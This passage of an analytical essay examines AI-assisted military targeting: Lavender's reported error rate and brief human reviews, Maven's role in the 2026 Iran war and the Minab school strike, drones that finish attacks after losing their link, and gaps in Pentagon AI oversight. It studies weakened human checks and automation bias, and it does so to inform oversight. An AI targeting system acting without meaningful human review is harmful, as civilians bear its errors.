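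The investigation also put Lavender's error rate at 10%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives as examples a person with the same name as a Hamas member and one who had inherited a phone number. Checking that a target is male catches few such mistakes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people on the list are there by mistake and that 20 of those are women. An officer who follows the procedure perfectly removes the 20 women but still approves the other 80 mistaken targets, which make up 8.2% of the remaining 980.

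All of this evidence comes from a few witnesses. The Conversation notes that the article cites six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence and that a parallel Guardian report used the same six, so the Guardian adds little independent confirmation. One source in the original article gave the 20-second figure, although a later commentary in +972 Magazine attributed it to "intelligence officers". The sources described conduct that reflects badly on themselves and their colleagues, so they are less likely to have invented it, but they may have wanted to shift blame from their own decisions to the machine or their commanders.

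The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but rejected the description. The Cove reports that military spokespeople called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said such systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called +972's figures "baseless in fact".

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military described what the system was for and the sources described how officers used it under pressure. A tool meant to help analysts can replace them if it produces targets faster than they can examine each one, and according to +972's commentary, these systems generated more targets in a day than people could in a year. But the figures directly contradict each other, and only records could resolve the contradiction. The most useful records would show how long each officer had a file open, which intelligence the officer looked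 at, and how many recommendations officers refused. If Lavender was wrong 10% of the time and officers refused almost none of its recommendations, their approval can't have caught many of its errors.

The Cove argues that an army needs a clear procedure whether officers took 20 seconds or 200, whether the error rate was 10% or 1%, and whether the list had 37,000 names or 3,700. An army does need the procedure in every case, but the numbers matter a great deal to the people on the list. Depending on which figures are correct, between 37 and 3,700 people were on it by mistake. An officer with 200 seconds can also open at least one intelligence report, while one with 20 probably can't.

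Peter Layton, writing in January 2025 for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argued that AI gives more weight to what it can count, steers people toward easier targets, and encourages both automation bias and a bias toward action. If he is right, giving officers more time would only partly solve the problem, because they would still be looking at a selection made by the software. However, his argument draws on the same disputed testimony, so it explains the reported behaviour without confirming that it happened.

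### Maven and the pace of strikes in Iran

The American system is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Maven's software detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The current version, Palantir's Maven Smart System, also combines satellite imagery, intelligence on enemy forces and the positions of friendly troops in one display. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it turns a detected object into a proposed target, compares the available weapons and gives a commander options. During the Iran war, the system included Anthropic's Claude, despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

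US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) takes the figure from The Washington Post. By day 38 the total exceeded 13,000, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer. That is about 340 a day, which fits a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks. These totals include any targets that US forces should not have hit.

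A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each target may have had longer than that, because many people can work in parallel. The number of reviewers is not public. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that in exercises 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so 20 is a reasonable number to try. The table is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. It assumes that each reviewer spends 12 hours a day reviewing targets and sees only the targets that US forces go on to strike.

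| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day, one review each | 1,000 targets a day, two separate reviews each | 340 targets a day, one review each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes | 3.5 hours |

With 2,000 people, the same assumptions would give 24 hours of work per target on the first day. Needing fewer staff therefore also greatly reduces the human attention each target can receive under Maven, unless the armed forces assign some of the freed staff to review targets.

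The true figures could be higher or lower. Planners had chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, and if they spread the reviews over four days, each target got four times as long. But reviewers also have other duties and spend time on targets they reject. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small", but the strike rate alone is not enough to tell whether he is right.

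### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls divided the two and they had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch.

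The number of deaths is less certain. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials gave higher totals in March, when the US government had not confirmed any figure.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it carried out the strike is strong. Within days, two US officials told Stewart and Ali (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*) that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. A United Nations fact-finding mission reached the same conclusion in September. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds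 to consider the strike a war crime.

Why it happened is known mainly from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. Their account has appeared in several outlets, but Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* credits it to Bloomberg, so the repetition is not corroboration. They describe this sequence:

1. The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
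2. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main database.
3. In late February, the order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for settling the target list. Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the work that used to take hours.
4. Maven received the outdated entry along with other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.
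5. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
6. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site.

Such a strike traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, which is more people than any two-person rule requires. But if they all start from the same database entry, they are in the same position as Swain and Guttmann's accountant, who can't find a believable error in the client's own records. If two in every 1,000 entries were as outdated as this one and nobody checked any other source, a list of 1,000 targets would contain two such mistakes however many people signed it.

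More time might not have helped either, because a reviewer with only the database entry would have found nothing wrong even in an hour. With a recent satellite image, a reviewer could have seen the soccer pitch in a minute or two. The analyst who noticed the changes was in a similar position to the captain of the Sides, whose correct judgment did not reach the Vincennes in time.

Palantir said it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. Palantir's reply is consistent with the account given by the officials, who blame staff for expecting a check that Maven did not perform. But the reply does not fully defend the system, because if users commonly believe that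 a program checks its sources, the designers should correct that belief on the screen as well as in the contract.

The missing civilian-harm review was probably the most independent check available, because civilian-harm teams map a target's civilian surroundings rather than only confirming that it is military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by about 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. The review had become routine but was never compulsory, and officials said it was unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

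The Pentagon's inquiry has moved slowly. In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By July, members of Congress were demanding the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a related intelligence review. Officials said in September that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released the report as of 26 November. The full report could establish who approved the target, what they saw and how long they looked, questions that the officials' account leaves mostly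 unanswered.

### Drones that finish an attack without their link

In Ukraine, the person who chooses the target often guides the weapon too. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio, and so can turn it away at the last moment. But devices near the target can jam the signal, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. Developers have responded with terminal autonomy, software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target in the video, the software tracks it, and the drone completes the attack even if the link fails.

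Suppose a pilot marks a vehicle 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, arriving 20 seconds later. The pilot can call off the attack during most of that time if the link holds, but not at all if it fails just after the target is marked.

This is not very different from a fire-and-forget missile, and by the American definitions the drone is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But twenty seconds is long enough for a soldier to surrender. The software may also lose the marked vehicle behind smoke and follow a similar one beside it, so that the drone hits something nobody approved.

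A drone that looks for a new target after losing its link is a much bigger step, since no person has chosen what it attacks. Russia's V2U can reportedly choose targets this way. The two kinds of drone may carry the same camera and computer and differ only in what their software does when the link is lost. An army that wants a person to choose every target could program its drones to continue toward a marked target but not to select another.

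Terminal autonomy can reduce both wrongful and failed attacks by helping a drone that loses its link reach the target the pilot chose. Without it, the drone usually misses or crashes, sometimes into bystanders. The alternative is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jamming doesn't affect it, so the pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

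The lost link also makes mistakes harder to count. A pilot whose screen has gone blank doesn't see what the drone hit, and unless a second drone films the impact, the army may record a strike on the wrong vehicle as a success. Even an honest army could therefore underestimate how often its drones hit the wrong target after the link is lost, when nobody can stop them.

### The GAO's review of ten AI projects

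Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon prepares its AI tools for such problems. The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and AI agents. The department reported 378 uses of AI in total as of February 2026.

KJZZ reports that officials for six of the ten Pentagon AI projects said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Most of the ten officials said their projects had taken at least first steps toward following them,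 and some of the projects were at an early stage.

Every system that helps choose targets carries some risk, and identifying it is part of a team's job. The four officials who reported no risks may therefore be a greater concern than those who did, unless their projects were too new for testing or had little to do with combat. The uncertainty about monitoring is more clearly a bad sign, because camouflage, terrain and tactics change after a system enters service.

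A sample of ten can show that a gap exists but not how common it is. If the GAO had drawn the projects at random, three answers of "don't know" out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It did not, so the uncertainty is even greater. The survey also recorded what officials said about their projects and did not test whether users catch the tools' mistakes.

The staffing figures describe a whole office, so they don't have this problem. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts in February. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and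 that 29 of the 64 steps in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations, to fill its staffing needs and to give the council a charter, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

### Whether AI support spares civilians

Supporters of these systems argue that better information improves decisions and reduces civilian deaths. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. There is some evidence that AI helps the attacker's own forces. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited it with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Faster warnings plausibly save aircrews, but that isn't evidence that the same tools help anyone distinguish a school from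 a barracks.

The closest thing to a test on civilians is not encouraging. In Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation, Namir Shabibi looks at Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the figures for the two years before and after:

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
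| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so nearly two-thirds of the increase comes from the larger number of strikes. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is small enough to be due to chance. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and his administration let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures don't show that it increased harm either, and nobody outside the Pentagon knows which strikes used it.

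During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle but still contributed to a mistake, because neither it nor the commander established who was inside. When a system detects more objects, the person approving strikes has to judge more often whether the people there are legitimate targets.

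AI could also be used to look for reasons *not* to strike. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), former Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos describes how, in Afghanistan in 2009, his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio traffic all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorized fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have prevented this, though he opposes letting machines make the decision in close combat. According to NDTV, several targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review.

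That would probably have worked for Minab, since the school had its own website. It would also take little work. If a program checks 1,000 targets, flags both of the two outdated ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, reviewers have about 52 flags to resolve. At half an hour each, that takes 26 hours, or 11% of the time that 20 reviewers have in a day. But people who clear 25 false alarms for every real one may start to clear them by habit, so a flagged target should stay off the list until somebody finds positive evidence that it is military.

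Palantir has added a tool of roughly this kind since the strike, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That is promising, but it is hard to judge the tool without knowing how many it missed. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm. The Pentagon could test the new tool by mixing past mistakes, including Minab and the 2021 Kabul drone strike that killed ten civilians, into a list of hundreds of valid targets. It could then compare how many of the mistakes reviewers catch with and without the tool's warnings.
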